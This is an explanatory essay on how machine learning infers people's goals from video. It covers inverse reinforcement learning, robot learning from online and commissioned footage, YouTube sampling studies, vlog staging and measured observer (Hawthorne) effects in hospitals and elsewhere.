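# Inferring people's private goals from video made for an audience

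## How machines infer goals from video, and where an audience comes in

Machine learning researchers train models on video of people so that the models can learn what people do and what they are trying to achieve. Some of this is online video, which people upload to public platforms on their own initiative. Some is commissioned footage, which researchers or companies ask or pay people to record as training data. Commissioned footage is sometimes egocentric, meaning that the person acting wears the camera. In most of this material, the demonstrator (the person whose recorded behaviour a model learns from) knew about the camera. People act differently when they know they are being watched or recorded, a change usually called the observer effect.

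The audience matters because many of the goals that researchers want machines to learn are ordinary ones that people pursue at home or at work without thinking about spectators. A private objective is what a person aims at when she believes that nobody is watching and that nobody will see the result as a performance. An audience motive is the part of her reason for acting that comes from being seen, whether she wants approval, income, attention or to have paid work accepted. Both may shape what she does in a video, but the standard methods for inferring goals from behavior assume only one goal.

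### Reward functions and the choice rule

A reward function is a rule that scores each situation or action by how desirable it is to a person or machine. The rule is easy to write down for chess. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the usual one: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. A program with that rule can improve by playing against itself. Nobody has an equally good rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is an attempt to recover the missing rule from behaviour. In an essay for Edge, Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee and learns something about how desirable coffee is to that owner in some circumstances.

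To get from conduct to numbers, the researcher needs an assumption about how people choose. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most current algorithms assume that people choose either perfectly or imperfectly in one of a couple of standard ways. In the version that matters most here, a person may take any of the available actions but takes the better ones more often. For two options, A and B, the rule is

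P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B)))

where P(A) is the probability of choosing A and exp is the exponential function. The value of an option is the reward it brings at once plus the rewards the person can expect afterwards, with later ones counting for less. If A and B are worth the same, P(A) is 0.5. If A is worth 1 more, she picks it about 73 per cent of the time; if it is worth 2 more, about 88 per cent. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to both values leaves the probability where it was. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, multiply the values by a further coefficient for how reliably the person picks the better option. A large coefficient describes somebody who almost never slips, and a coefficient of zero makes every choice a coin toss.

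Estimation applies the rule in reverse, working from a person's choices to the values behind them. Consider a person who wipes the kitchen counter after dinner on nine evenings out of ten. If wiping it and leaving it were worth the same to her, the probability of that exact record would be about 0.001. With a difference of 4 in favour of wiping, it would be about 0.015, since somebody so keen would seldom skip an evening. The probability peaks at about 0.039 when the difference is 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), so the estimate is 2.2. Inverse reinforcement learning does the same for long sequences of choices, searching for the reward function that makes the whole recorded sequence most likely. Rawat and Rust describe a large-scale use of it, in which researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance,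 hills, safety and scenery. The routes it recommended improved on the earlier ones by 16 to 24 per cent on a measure of global route quality. Drivers seldom choose a route to please people who will later read the trip log.

The method has weaknesses that an audience makes worse. Rawat and Rust stress that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well, so behaviour alone may not show which one a person has. The researcher must also decide what the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as an implicit choice among everything the person could have done, and they warn that nobody observes those alternatives and that a wrong guess about them can spoil the estimate.

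Economists, who arrived at much the same formula under the name of dynamic discrete choice, explain that choices look random because the analyst sees only part of what the person sees. They model the unseen part as random shocks to the value of each option. An audience may well be among the things the analyst cannot see, but it pushes towards the same options every time, so collecting more footage of the same kind makes a researcher surer of the estimate without bringing it closer to the private objective.

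### Progress models and pretraining

A progress model takes a video and a task description and estimates how far the task has advanced, usually from 0 to 1. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody picking up a spoon and holding it beside a tray, where progress is 0 at the start and 1 when the spoon is in place. This helps in robotics because a robot learns little during a long task if its only signal is "done" or "not done" at the end. With a running estimate, engineers can reward useful steps, notice when a robot is stuck or undoing its own work, and sort good recordings from bad. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many ways to build these models, most commonly with training labels that treat later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion.

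Pretraining means training a model on a large, general body of data before adapting it to a particular job with a smaller, specialised dataset. Robotics needs it because recordings of robots at work are expensive and narrow, whereas video of people is plentiful. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that robots will learn basic skills such as grasping from robot data, and learn from human video which movements and steps make up a whole task, including tasks that no robot has yet recorded. Wang and colleagues distinguish four ways that researchers use human video. They convert it into demonstrations in a robot's own format, extract signals such as hand paths, points of contact or degree of progress, train the part of a system that turns images into usable features, or train models to predict what will happen next. One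 system they describe, GR-1, first learned to predict the coming frames of first-person video and then learned robot actions.

These methods all assume that the recorded person is trying to achieve the result the camera shows. *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) formalizes this assumption. The filmed human and the robot may have different bodies and different physics, but they share one reward function for each task, which the system must infer from video alone. The method trains a classifier to judge whether two videos show the same task, then uses its score as the robot's reward. Adding varied human clips to the robot data raised task success in unfamiliar settings by 15 to 20 percentage points.

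That result is good evidence for the assumption when the goal is the visible outcome itself. If the task is to move two objects apart, it hardly matters why somebody moved them. It is much weaker evidence about what people want, because a task classifier never has to distinguish a person who wants the objects apart from one who wants a clip of them moving apart. Pretraining depends on the assumption less directly. A model that predicts the next frame doesn't have to infer motives, and actions performed for an audience obey the same physics as any others. But the assumption matters again when engineers use such a model to choose or score behaviour. McCarthy and colleagues describe rewards that encourage a robot to match a video model's predictions, which depend on what people did in its training footage.

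### The case for filmed evidence

Russell has made the optimistic argument most plainly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he repeats the principle from his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour. There is "plenty of data about human actions", he writes in the Edge essay, including most of what people have written, filmed or observed directly. He thinks it crucial that this record also contains people's attitudes to those actions. He made the point again in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), using the example of films of people doing things and others reacting to them. A machine could learn from such a record that a family values its cat more than the meat it would provide, even if nobody had written that down as a rule.

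Russell thinks it is hard to infer people's values from their actions. He says people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and have limited powers of computation, so their actions do not always reflect what they value. Their values also differ. He proposes that the designer give the machine a very broad initial range of guesses about human values and make it averse to risk, so that it consults people at length before any serious action. This also guards against misread video, since a machine that asks can find out that it was wrong. But it works only if the initial range includes the possibility that somebody acted for the camera. Otherwise each new recording narrows the guesses around the wrong goal, and the machine has less and less reason to ask.

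Surveys of learning from video discuss its limits from the robot's point of view. McCarthy and colleagues note that internet video lacks records of actions in a form a robot could execute, labels for reward or goal, and information about touch and force. They add that human bodies, camera positions and surroundings differ from the robot's, that people in videos may do things that are sub-optimal or irrelevant for the robot, and that some useful tasks rarely appear. A model also can't easily tell which changes on the screen the person caused. They say none of these problems has been fully solved. Their list of fundamental challenges does not include the reason somebody made the video. The closest item is the missing goal label, but a researcher who fills it in from the visible result has already assumed that the result was the person's goal.

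### One kitchen, four occasions

A woman might clean the same kitchen on four occasions. On an ordinary evening, alone, she clears the sink, wipes the part of the counter she will need for breakfast and leaves a pan to soak. On a Saturday she cleans for her lifestyle channel, with a lamp on the shelf and a phone on a tripod. Another day she teaches her nephew, who is about to start work in a café, so she slows down, does things in a strict order and shows him the underside of the tap. Russell notes in his slides *AI: The Story So Far* that a person with somebody to teach has a reason to do more than display the best behaviour. On the fourth occasion she cleans for pay, wearing a camera on her head, for a company that collects recordings of housework.

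If the task description is "clean the kitchen", a progress model could give all four a score near 1 by the end. Her private goal is apparent from the ordinary evening, when she stopped at the breakfast corner, but nobody recorded that evening.

An audience affects the recordings through the choice of what to film, the person's behaviour, staging and editing. The choice of what to film matters even if the camera doesn't change how she behaves. She films the big Saturday clean and never the evening with the soaking pan. Suppose she posts only evenings on which she wiped the counter. A researcher then sees ten wipings out of ten, and under the choice rule a larger difference in value always makes that record more probable. The formula therefore gives no finite estimate of how much she cares, although it gave 2.2 on the full record of nine evenings out of ten.

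Her behaviour also changes, which is the observer effect in the strict sense. She really does clean the kitchen on Saturday, but she scrubs longest where the camera points and ignores the top of the fridge. In the choice rule, the value of wiping the visible counter now includes her viewers' approval. A researcher who fits a single reward function therefore gets the sum of that approval and the value she herself places on cleaning.

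Staged footage is video in which people act out an activity they would not otherwise be doing at that time or in that way. Someone paid to record herself cleaning a kitchen that is already clean may wipe a spotless counter, or spill flour to have something to wipe up. A researcher who takes the scene at face value will suppose that she chose between a clean counter and a floury one, which is the kind of mistake about alternatives that worried Jeon and colleagues. Her actual choice was between making the recording and losing the fee, and the counter would have been clean without the recording. So her behavior is almost no evidence of how much she minds flour, even if it clearly shows how to remove it.

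Editing comes last, and somebody other than the demonstrator may do it. The Saturday film loses the phone call, the ten minutes spent looking for the scourer and the patch she had to do twice. Wang and colleagues warn that elapsed time is a poor guide to progress, because a pause adds time without advancing the task and recovering from a mistake may mean undoing earlier steps. Cutting such moments makes progress look steady. It also removes evidence about the person, because the time somebody will give to a dull job is one of the better signs of how much she wants it done, and a ninety-second film of a two-hour clean does not show how long she was prepared to spend on the oven.

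## Finding out who online video was made for

The woman who films her Saturday clean wants strangers to watch it. Many people upload video for other reasons, so the wish for an audience may shape their footage less, or differently. To find such footage, a researcher has to know what the platforms hold besides the videos that strangers watch. That is hard to learn about YouTube, which offers no way to draw a random sample of its videos.

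### What people upload

Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier at the end of its web address. The identifier encodes a number between zero and about 18.4 quintillion, which YouTube appears to assign at random. Guessing identifiers at random and keeping the ones that lead to a video therefore produces a random sample of the site. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Dialing for Videos*. Ethan Zuckerman, who worked on the project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, calculates in the blog post *How big is YouTube?* that if YouTube held a billion videos, about one guess in 18.4 billion would find one. The team improved the odds by using YouTube's search engine, which ignores capitalization, so one search checks many identifiers. They still needed months to collect just over 10,000 videos.

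They then used those videos to check a faster method from 2011, which finds only videos with a hyphen in the identifier. The two samples were similar enough that the group now relies on the faster method. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) report in *TubeStats and TokStats* that a new YouTube sample takes them a few hours to collect, while a TikTok sample takes months, even though half of each TikTok identifier is the time of posting. They publish the YouTube statistics on a website where anyone can see how a given view count compares with the whole platform.

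Most videos have hardly any audience. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) reports that the median video had 41 views in 2024 and that billions of videos have fewer than 10. In the first sample, from 2022, only 4 per cent had more than 10,000 views. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube*, the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's summary of that sample, reports that sixteen videos accounted for more than half of all the views, while 72.6 per cent of videos had no comments and 88.7 per cent had no likes.

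These figures don't measure how large an audience uploaders wanted, and someone with 41 views may have hoped for a million. To learn more about what people were doing, the team watched about a thousand of the videos and coded them by hand. Zuckerman and McGrady say their planned questions about earnings and editing were mostly irrelevant because so little of the material was professional. The videos included classified ads, condominium board meetings, homework assignments, family birthdays and messages to friends. A small audience is enough for such videos, since someone selling a used car needs only one buyer and a condominium board needs to reach only the residents who missed the meeting.

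Comparing languages also suggests that people use a public site for private messages. In *One Platform, Four Languages*, McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) drew random samples of videos in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. The Hindi sample had the largest share of videos with no more than one view, yet the smallest share with no more than one like. Viewers who like nearly everything they see probably know the person who made it. Zuckerman and McGrady report that comments on such videos used terms of endearment, which suggested that spouses or relatives had written them. They are still investigating, partly through interviews, whether Hindi speakers often make public videos for friends and family.

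Random sampling removes the platform's influence on which videos a researcher sees, but the uploader's choices remain. Zuckerman and McGrady compare it to a Budapest archive of about 100,000 faulty photographs from the 1980s. Customers of the state photo laboratory could ask for only the good prints, technicians threw the bad ones away, and researchers later rescued some of them from the bins. The pictures show patterned curtains, faux tiger rugs and other details of private homes that a curator might never have collected, but somebody still chose to photograph each of those rooms. Similarly, a random sample of YouTube might well include the woman's film of her nephew's lesson, if she uploaded it for him, but it can't include anything she didn't film.

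A random sample of YouTube videos isn't much use as training data for household robots. Nearly 30 per cent of the hand-coded videos were about video games. Suppose that one public video in a thousand shows somebody doing housework. YouTube held about 15 billion public videos in mid-2024, so about 15 million would show housework, but a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten of them. Random sampling is better suited to measuring how much a training set differs from what people ordinarily upload than to building a training set.

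### What search and recommendation return

Researchers who need thousands of kitchen videos usually find them by searching. YouTube earns money from attention, so it has good reason to rank videos that already have viewers above equally relevant ones that don't. Zuckerman and McGrady cite an estimate that recommendations drive almost three-quarters of the site's traffic. Zheng and colleagues say that keyword searches systematically oversample popular videos, and that outsiders can't tell whether the search engine leaves out videos below some level of popularity. They suggest comparing any collection with the random sample, in which a video with 150 views, which many creators would consider a flop, is in the 68th percentile.

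Many researchers search YouTube through its API, the official interface for computer programs, but the same query can return different videos when repeated. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) found these differences even for hours in which people had uploaded few videos. Its results suggest that the API samples videos according to how much interest a topic attracts at a given time, and sometimes returns nothing when interest is low. If so, a researcher can get an empty result for a quiet hour in which people did upload relevant videos.

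The rules that dataset builders apply after the search can further narrow the range of audiences the videos were made for. Discarding every video with fewer than 1,000 views to avoid junk would remove about 87 per cent of public YouTube, based on the 2022 sample, presumably including most of the meetings, birthdays and classified advertisements. A threshold of 10,000 views would remove about 96 per cent. The remaining videos may be sharper and better lit, but their makers are much more likely to have wanted strangers to watch.

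A rule about speech can have a similar effect. In *Identifying Visible Actions in Lifestyle Vlogs*, Ignat, Burdick and colleagues (2019) wanted to match spoken descriptions to visible actions, so they dropped videos that averaged less than half a word per second. The rule suited that purpose, but people rarely describe their chores aloud unless they are talking to somebody, so it also selects people who are addressing an audience.

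### Searching for an action by name

A search for an ordinary activity tends to return unusual examples of it, because people don't film and title things that everybody does every day. Ignat and colleagues report that a search for "drinking tea" returned mainly unusual videos, such as dogs or birds drinking tea. In *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions*, Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues (2017) describe a gap between the real world and the world of tagged things. They found that searching for "opening a microwave" gave few good results, and that image searches for "bedroom" gave staged pictures, nearly always with the bed made.

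An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose people drink tea a million times for every time a bird does. Suppose also that the bird's owner uploads and titles a video half the time, while someone who sees a person drinking tea does so once in ten million times. For every million cups people drink, there will be 0.1 videos of people and 0.5 of birds, so the search will return five videos of birds for each video of a person. A goal inferred from these results would be one that people had when something funny was happening in front of them.

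Fouhey and colleagues proposed looking for everyday actions inside videos about something else. They used lifestyle vlogs, in which people show their daily lives under titles such as "Daily Cleaning Routine!". They wrote 823 queries in English and 13 other European languages and took up to the top 1,000 YouTube results for each, which gave 216,000 different videos. Only 23 per cent were relevant. To pick out relevant videos without downloading them all, they labelled 1,500 by hand and trained a simple classifier on the four thumbnail images that YouTube provides for each video. That left 20,000 videos, which they cut into clips wherever the camera moved. They then discarded moving shots, filtered the clips with a similar classifier, and paid workers to remove those in which nobody touched anything. The finished dataset, VLOG, has 114,000 clips from 10,700 uploaders and contains a little over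 14 days of footage.

The indirect method did find more examples of ordinary actions. VLOG contains 296 clips of people using microwaves, although nobody had searched for microwaves. An earlier collection of photographs, whose makers had searched for microwaves directly, had 22. Across 15 kinds of object that could be compared, VLOG had on average five times as many examples as the largest previous dataset, and had fewer only for doors.

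Fouhey and colleagues also tested what models had learned from collections that people had gathered by name. One classifier had learned to recognise places from 1.8 million labelled photographs. Given five guesses, it was right 85 per cent of the time on similar photographs but 43 per cent of the time on frames from VLOG, where it often mistook kitchens for laboratories or an ice cream parlour. Human annotators agreed on the frames, so they weren't inherently confusing. The original photographs showed uncluttered counters and made beds from far enough away to show off the room, and the classifier did worse the closer the camera came to the objects. Similarly, when a refrigerator detector confidently reported a refrigerator, it was right 96 per cent of the time in its original test but 44 per cent of the time in VLOG.

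This is strong evidence that searching by name gives a poor picture of what homes look like, but it doesn't show that lifestyle vlogs give a good picture of what people want. Fouhey and colleagues concede that the routines are "at some level, aspirational", citing a journalist's article on the genre. They argue that the individual actions are still realistic. A vlogger may not really get up at seven every day for black coffee, but she pours it as anyone would. A robot could therefore learn to pour from such a clip, but it would be risky for it to conclude that she likes early mornings.

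VLOG's filters also make its audience hard to see. The researchers wanted hands and objects, so they filtered out clips of people talking to the camera or asking viewers to subscribe. The remaining clips often look like unobserved domestic life, such as a hand opening a drawer or a woman folding a towel. Yet Fouhey and colleagues say that many of the videos were filmed on tripods and that their makers were motivated, some by advertising income. Much of the evidence for this is missing from the finished clips.

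Vloggers often explain what they are trying to do, but the actions they mention may not appear on screen. Ignat and colleagues tested how often they do, using 177 videos from ten YouTube channels with detailed narration. Software extracted 14,769 phrases that looked like actions, and paid annotators judged 4,340 of them, about 29 per cent, to be visible. Some of the rest were fragments that the software had wrongly taken for actions, so the figure does not mean that vloggers mostly describe things they don't do. But a researcher who uses narration to label goals would need to check each label against the picture.

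### A working day on screen

Chattopadhyay, Zimmermann and Ford (2021) compare filmed life with reported life more directly in *Reel Life vs. Real Life*. They studied 130 YouTube videos in which software developers show a day in their lives, recorded when each activity began and ended on screen, and sorted the activities into ten categories. Health, exercise and lifestyle took 47.3 per cent of the screen time, while coding and closely related tasks took 11.1 per cent. Meetings took 8.4 per cent and time with family and friends 8.1 per cent.

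They had found the videos mainly by searching YouTube, so the sample was skewed toward popular videos. The average video had about 270,800 views, and even the least popular had 83, twice the median for the whole platform.

For comparison, the researchers surveyed 335 developers at one large software company about a typical day. Sixty-nine per cent said they spent more than an hour coding, and 80 per cent said the same of related tasks such as testing and debugging. About half spent more than an hour in meetings. Only 17 per cent spent more than an hour on their health, and 24 per cent on lifestyle activities. The respondents chose from bands of time, such as "2 - 4 hours", so the survey does not give a total for the working day. They also estimated their own time, and did so during the COVID-19 pandemic, when most of them were working from home.

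The figures do not quite show that the vlogs hide the coding. A vlog covers the whole day, and two hours of coding is 12.5 per cent of a 16-hour waking day. One vlogger did estimate spending "maybe a couple hours per day" in the editor. The lifestyle share is harder to reconcile with the survey, since 47.3 per cent of 16 hours would be about seven and a half hours of food, exercise, shopping and gadgets. Part of the gap arises because the category also includes meals, short breaks, laundry and office tours. Much of the rest probably arises because vloggers favour what is pleasant to watch. They usually showed coding as a sped-up sequence with the screen blurred, and one left out a job interview he was conducting because filming it would have been inappropriate. Fifty-four of the videos showed people at work without saying what they were doing, because of company policy or a wish for privacy.

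So screen time is a bad measure of how much somebody values an activity. A model that used it as one would infer that these developers value wellness about four times as much as writing software. Confidentiality rules and the dullness of watching someone type would distort the estimate, as would any wish to impress.

The survey included a small experiment that bears more directly on the audience. Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked respondents to imagine making such a vlog for one of three randomly assigned purposes: building a personal brand, raising awareness of software as a career, or promoting diversity in the profession. Respondents then said which activities they would show more than in real life. Among those with the diversity purpose, 56 per cent would show more mentoring, against 33 per cent of those raising awareness of the career. For breaks, the figures were 18 and 9 per cent.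 The people in each group had much the same jobs, so the difference came from whom they were addressing and why. Nobody filmed anything, and people may not do what they say they would do. Still, the result suggests that correcting a keen vlogger's footage also requires knowing what she wants her viewers to think.

### Likes and the supply of video

Viewers respond to a video after it is posted, so their approval can affect only what its maker does next. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people learn from likes the way laboratory animals learn from food. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the others used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening, where money was less likely to be a motive.

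Their model concerns the time between posts. Making a post takes effort, which weighs more heavily when posts follow one another quickly, but waiting means missing likes. If τ is the gap between posts, C the effort and R the average rate at which likes arrive, then in a simple version of this trade-off a person chooses the τ that minimizes C/τ + Rτ. The minimum is at τ = √(C/R), so a person whose likes arrive four times as fast should wait half as long. In the researchers' model, people adjust their waiting time after each post according to whether it earned more or less than they had come to expect, rather than calculating the best gap.

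For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than one in which likes had no effect. The gap between a person's posts was about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when their recent rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the gaps were 8 per cent shorter for men's fashion, 16 per cent for women's fashion and 18 per cent for gardening.

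Because something else might lead people both to earn more likes and to post more often, the researchers also ran an experiment with 176 participants. Each person could post humorous images as often as they liked for 25 minutes. The likes they received appeared to come from other participants, but the researchers set the number and changed it halfway through. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19.

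The study doesn't cover what people posted, so we don't know whether a gardener who learned from likes to post sooner also learned to photograph roses rather than compost. Most of the posts were images, and filming and editing a video takes more effort than uploading a photograph, so the size of the effect may differ for video.

Even so, a change in timing alone can affect the footage a researcher collects. If the gap between posts is 18 per cent shorter, a person posts about 22 per cent more often. Suppose the woman with the kitchen gets more likes for a spotless room than for a plain one. She will post more often during a run of spotless rooms and less often during a run of plain ones, so spotless rooms will be overrepresented on her channel even if likes never influence how she cleans.

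Likes probably influence the content as well, though the evidence for this is weaker. Zuckerman and McGrady quote the media scholar Lauren Berliner, who sees YouTube as a feedback loop that encourages people to conform to norms. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that developers may choose unusual stories, add humour and suspense, and follow trends to stand out. These are reasonable judgements by people who have watched a lot of online video, but neither is backed by measurements of how much creators change after a success.

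### Scenes staged for strangers

Online video can be staged too. In an extreme case, the faked animal rescue, people put an animal in danger and then film themselves saving it. As with the spilled flour, a researcher who takes the scene at face value misidentifies the alternatives the person chose between, but here the result is worse. Each rescue raises the researcher's estimate of how much the rescuer cares, when it should lower it, because he preferred a frightened animal with a video to a safe animal without one. This kind of staging can reverse the sign of an inferred goal, whereas an ordinary vlogger's exaggeration mostly changes its size.

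One way to catch such clips is to look at who filmed them. Few people come across an animal in mortal danger more than once or twice in their lives, so a channel with a new rescue every week is suspicious unless it belongs to a shelter or a vet. A steady camera that was already running before the danger appeared is also suspicious, although security cameras and dashboard cameras record real accidents this way.

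Milder staging is common and mostly harmless. Many lifestyle vlogs start in the morning, which is why VLOG has so many clips of beds. But somebody who films herself waking up has usually already got up to start the camera and gone back to bed. The clip can't show when she wakes, but it still shows how she pulls back a duvet.

### Sorting clips by intended audience

It is best to sort videos by audience before cutting them into clips. The researcher should save the complete video along with its title, description, comments, view and like counts, upload date and the uploader's identity. Datasets of trimmed clips usually lack these materials, which may be impossible to collect later if the uploader deletes the video.

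Three categories cover most cases: video for strangers, video for people the uploader knows, and video that serves a practical purpose, such as storage or homework, for which the number of viewers hardly matters. A fourth should hold videos that nobody can place. A video may belong in more than one category. Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted three kinds of motive in their 130 vlogs, and the counts add up to 153, so some vlogs had more than one. It is therefore better to give each video a probability for each category than a single label.

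None of the signals is reliable on its own, and they fail in different ways. The last column of the table lists the errors a researcher should expect.

| Signal | What it suggests | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of views | A high count means that strangers have watched | It measures the audience that came. A failed influencer and a condominium board may both have ten views, and a family clip may spread by accident |
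| Title that is still a camera file name, such as one beginning "IMG_" | The uploader gave little thought to strangers | It misses everyone who typed a title, and careless people may also want viewers |
| Affectionate comments from relatives | The video is for family | Most videos have no comments, and fans can be affectionate too |
| Many likes from few viewers | The viewers know the uploader | Habits of liking differ between languages, and most videos have no likes |
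| Greeting to viewers, or a request to subscribe | The video is for strangers | Children imitate their favourite creators in videos for nobody in particular, and editors may cut the greeting |
| Tripod, good lighting and a tidy frame | The maker planned for viewers | Anyone alone needs to prop up the phone, and skilled creators can look casual on purpose |
| The uploader's other videos | A long run of "routine" videos suggests a channel with a public | One account may hold both product reviews and birthday parties |

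The researcher should first check the uploader's other videos, because one clip of a hand wiping a counter reveals little about its intended audience. If the account has a hundred cleaning videos with similar titles, the clip was almost certainly made for strangers. If it has a wedding, two school concerts and a broken boiler, the clip was probably made for somebody the uploader knows, perhaps the landlord. The researcher can then use signs in the video and the comments to settle doubtful cases. View counts should come last, and only in comparison with videos of a similar age in the same language. They are the easiest signal to obtain, but also the one most likely to make the researcher confuse a wish for privacy with a lack of success.

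People who know the language and the culture should label a random portion of the videos by hand. Zuckerman and McGrady say that when they watched random videos, their main experience was not understanding them. More than one person should label each video so that the researcher can measure agreement. Annotators in Ignat and colleagues' study only had to say whether an action was visible, and their agreement was merely fair (0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Judging whom a stranger meant to address is likely to be harder. If the researcher can contact some uploaders, their answers are a better check than a third annotator's labels, though uploaders may not remember whom a video was for or may prefer a flattering account.

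Sorting also raises a privacy question, because the videos that look most promising for inferring private goals are those whose makers least expected a stranger to study them. Some uploaders may not realise that their videos are public. Zheng and colleagues keep neither the video nor the audio from their random samples. They planned to publish data without any field that could identify a video, and to give the full records only to researchers who agree not to identify or expose anyone. Researchers who train a model on the footage itself cannot be this cautious, which is a good reason to ask uploaders for permission. Asking also tells uploaders that their videos will have another audience.

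Finally, the researcher needs to know how often the sorting is wrong in their own collection, because a signal that works very well in one collection can work poorly in another. Suppose a test accepts 80 per cent of the videos made for friends and family and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others. In a random sample where 70 videos in 100 are for friends and family, it accepts 56 of them and 1.5 others, so 97 per cent of its choices are right. Among search results, perhaps only 2 videos in 100 are for friends and family. The test then accepts 1.6 of them and 4.9 others, so three-quarters of the videos it accepts were made for strangers.

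## Estimating how much being watched changes conduct

Even after establishing that the woman filmed her Saturday clean for strangers, a researcher still doesn't know how differently she would have cleaned alone. Finding out requires measuring the same activity with and without the person knowing they are observed. Researchers have rarely done this in private homes, but they have done it in hospitals, clinics and police forces, where the conduct matters enough to justify the trouble. The measured effects range from none to a threefold difference, so a practitioner has to decide which of these cases a given home video resembles.

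### The Hawthorne factory

People often call the observer effect the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric telephone factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers between 1924 and 1933. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, recovered the factory's lighting data, which scholars had believed lost and nobody had formally analysed for decades. They found that the remarkable patterns in earlier accounts were "entirely fictional". Those accounts claimed that output rose both when researchers raised the lighting and when they lowered it, because workers were responding to the attention. Some of the confusion arose because the researchers changed the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, and measured output on Mondays. Workers were always more productive on Mondays, even when nobody was studying them (Wilson Quarterly, 2011).

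Some evidence of an effect survived the reanalysis. *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited* (Organizations and Markets, 2009) quotes Levitt and List as reporting that output tended to be higher during experiments, and that it responded more to changes the experimenters made in the light than to natural ones. Comparing the two kinds of change is a good test because a worker's eyes respond to light whatever its source, but only a deliberate change tells her that somebody is experimenting. Levitt and List call this evidence weak, and it gives no figure that could be applied to a kitchen.

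*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected 19 studies designed to measure how taking part in research changes behaviour, all but one of them in the health sciences. Twelve found a statistically significant effect on at least one measure, five clearly found none, and two were probably too small to tell. In the eight studies where people knew they were being observed or studied, the pooled odds of a behaviour (the chance that a person does it divided by the chance that they don't) were 1.21 times as high. If half the people would have acted that way unobserved, about 55 per cent would do so when observed. For people who had only answered questions about their behaviour, the ratio was 1.07, which would raise 50 per cent to about 52.

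McCambridge and colleagues warn against relying on these averages because the studies differed so much, and they conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect. For health workers, they think the size of the effect probably depends very much on what the person is doing. The individual studies support this. Obstetricians who knew that researchers were checking their estimates of unborn babies' weight came within 10 per cent of the true weight 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.9 per cent in earlier records. Being watched presumably made little difference because obstetricians already try to get the weight right. Academic reviewers who knew they were in a study wrote reviews no better than those of reviewers who didn't.

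Estimates of the effect of observation vary widely even for prescribing decisions alone. Ten American paediatricians agreed to let researchers tape their consultations for what they thought was a study of communication. They prescribed antibiotics, which do nothing against viruses, in 17 per cent of viral cases when observed and 46 per cent when not. But the unobserved figure came from medical records, and McCambridge and colleagues think comparing the two sources probably introduced bias. In another study, 14 clinicians reviewed their cases with researchers, and 77 colleagues did not. Both groups prescribed the antibiotics under study in about 42 per cent of cellulitis cases. The results may differ because the paediatricians were being taped, with a parent present, when they made their decisions, whereas a case review puts no observer in the room.

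### Hand washing with and without an auditor

Hospitals provide the best evidence on the size of the effect, because staff should clean their hands many times a day, auditors check whether they do, and there are now several ways to measure hand cleaning when no auditor is present. A hospital can ask someone on the ward to count secretly, or it can fit dispensers that log each use. Brinda Gokul and a colleague, reviewing this literature for a World Bank blog, describe a hospital that also tracked where its auditors were, so that researchers could tell which dispensers an auditor could see. The table includes that hospital, an intensive care unit in São Paulo (covered in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*), and a study of electronic dispensers (cited in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*). Percentages show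 how often staff cleaned their hands when they should have.

| Setting | Unwatched | Watched | How researchers measured unwatched conduct | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five intensive care units | 29% | 45% | A research nurse counted covertly, ten months earlier | McCambridge and colleagues |
| One intensive care unit, in two rounds | 47% and 48% | 55% and 56% | The same two clinicians counted covertly | McCambridge and colleagues |
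| Intensive care, São Paulo | 40.3% | 56.3% and 64.7%, in two phases | Infrared sensors and electronic counters | *Comparing human to electronic observers* |
| Acute care hospital | 1.48 uses an hour | 3.75 uses an hour | Dispensers out of the auditor's sight | Gokul |
| Hospital with electronic dispensers | 8 uses an hour | 21 uses an hour | Dispenser logs with no observer present | *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect* |

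The difference is in the same direction in every row, but the sizes are not directly comparable. The counts per hour depend on how busy a ward was, and auditors may visit busy places. In São Paulo the unwatched figure covers 26,421 occasions at all hours, while human observers saw fewer than 1,500, so some of the gap may come from when they visited. When the São Paulo researchers checked the sensors against human observers watching the same rooms, the two agreed fairly well (51.0 per cent by sensor and 56.3 by eye in one phase, 70.6 and 64.7 in the next), so the sensors cannot have missed most of the hand washing.

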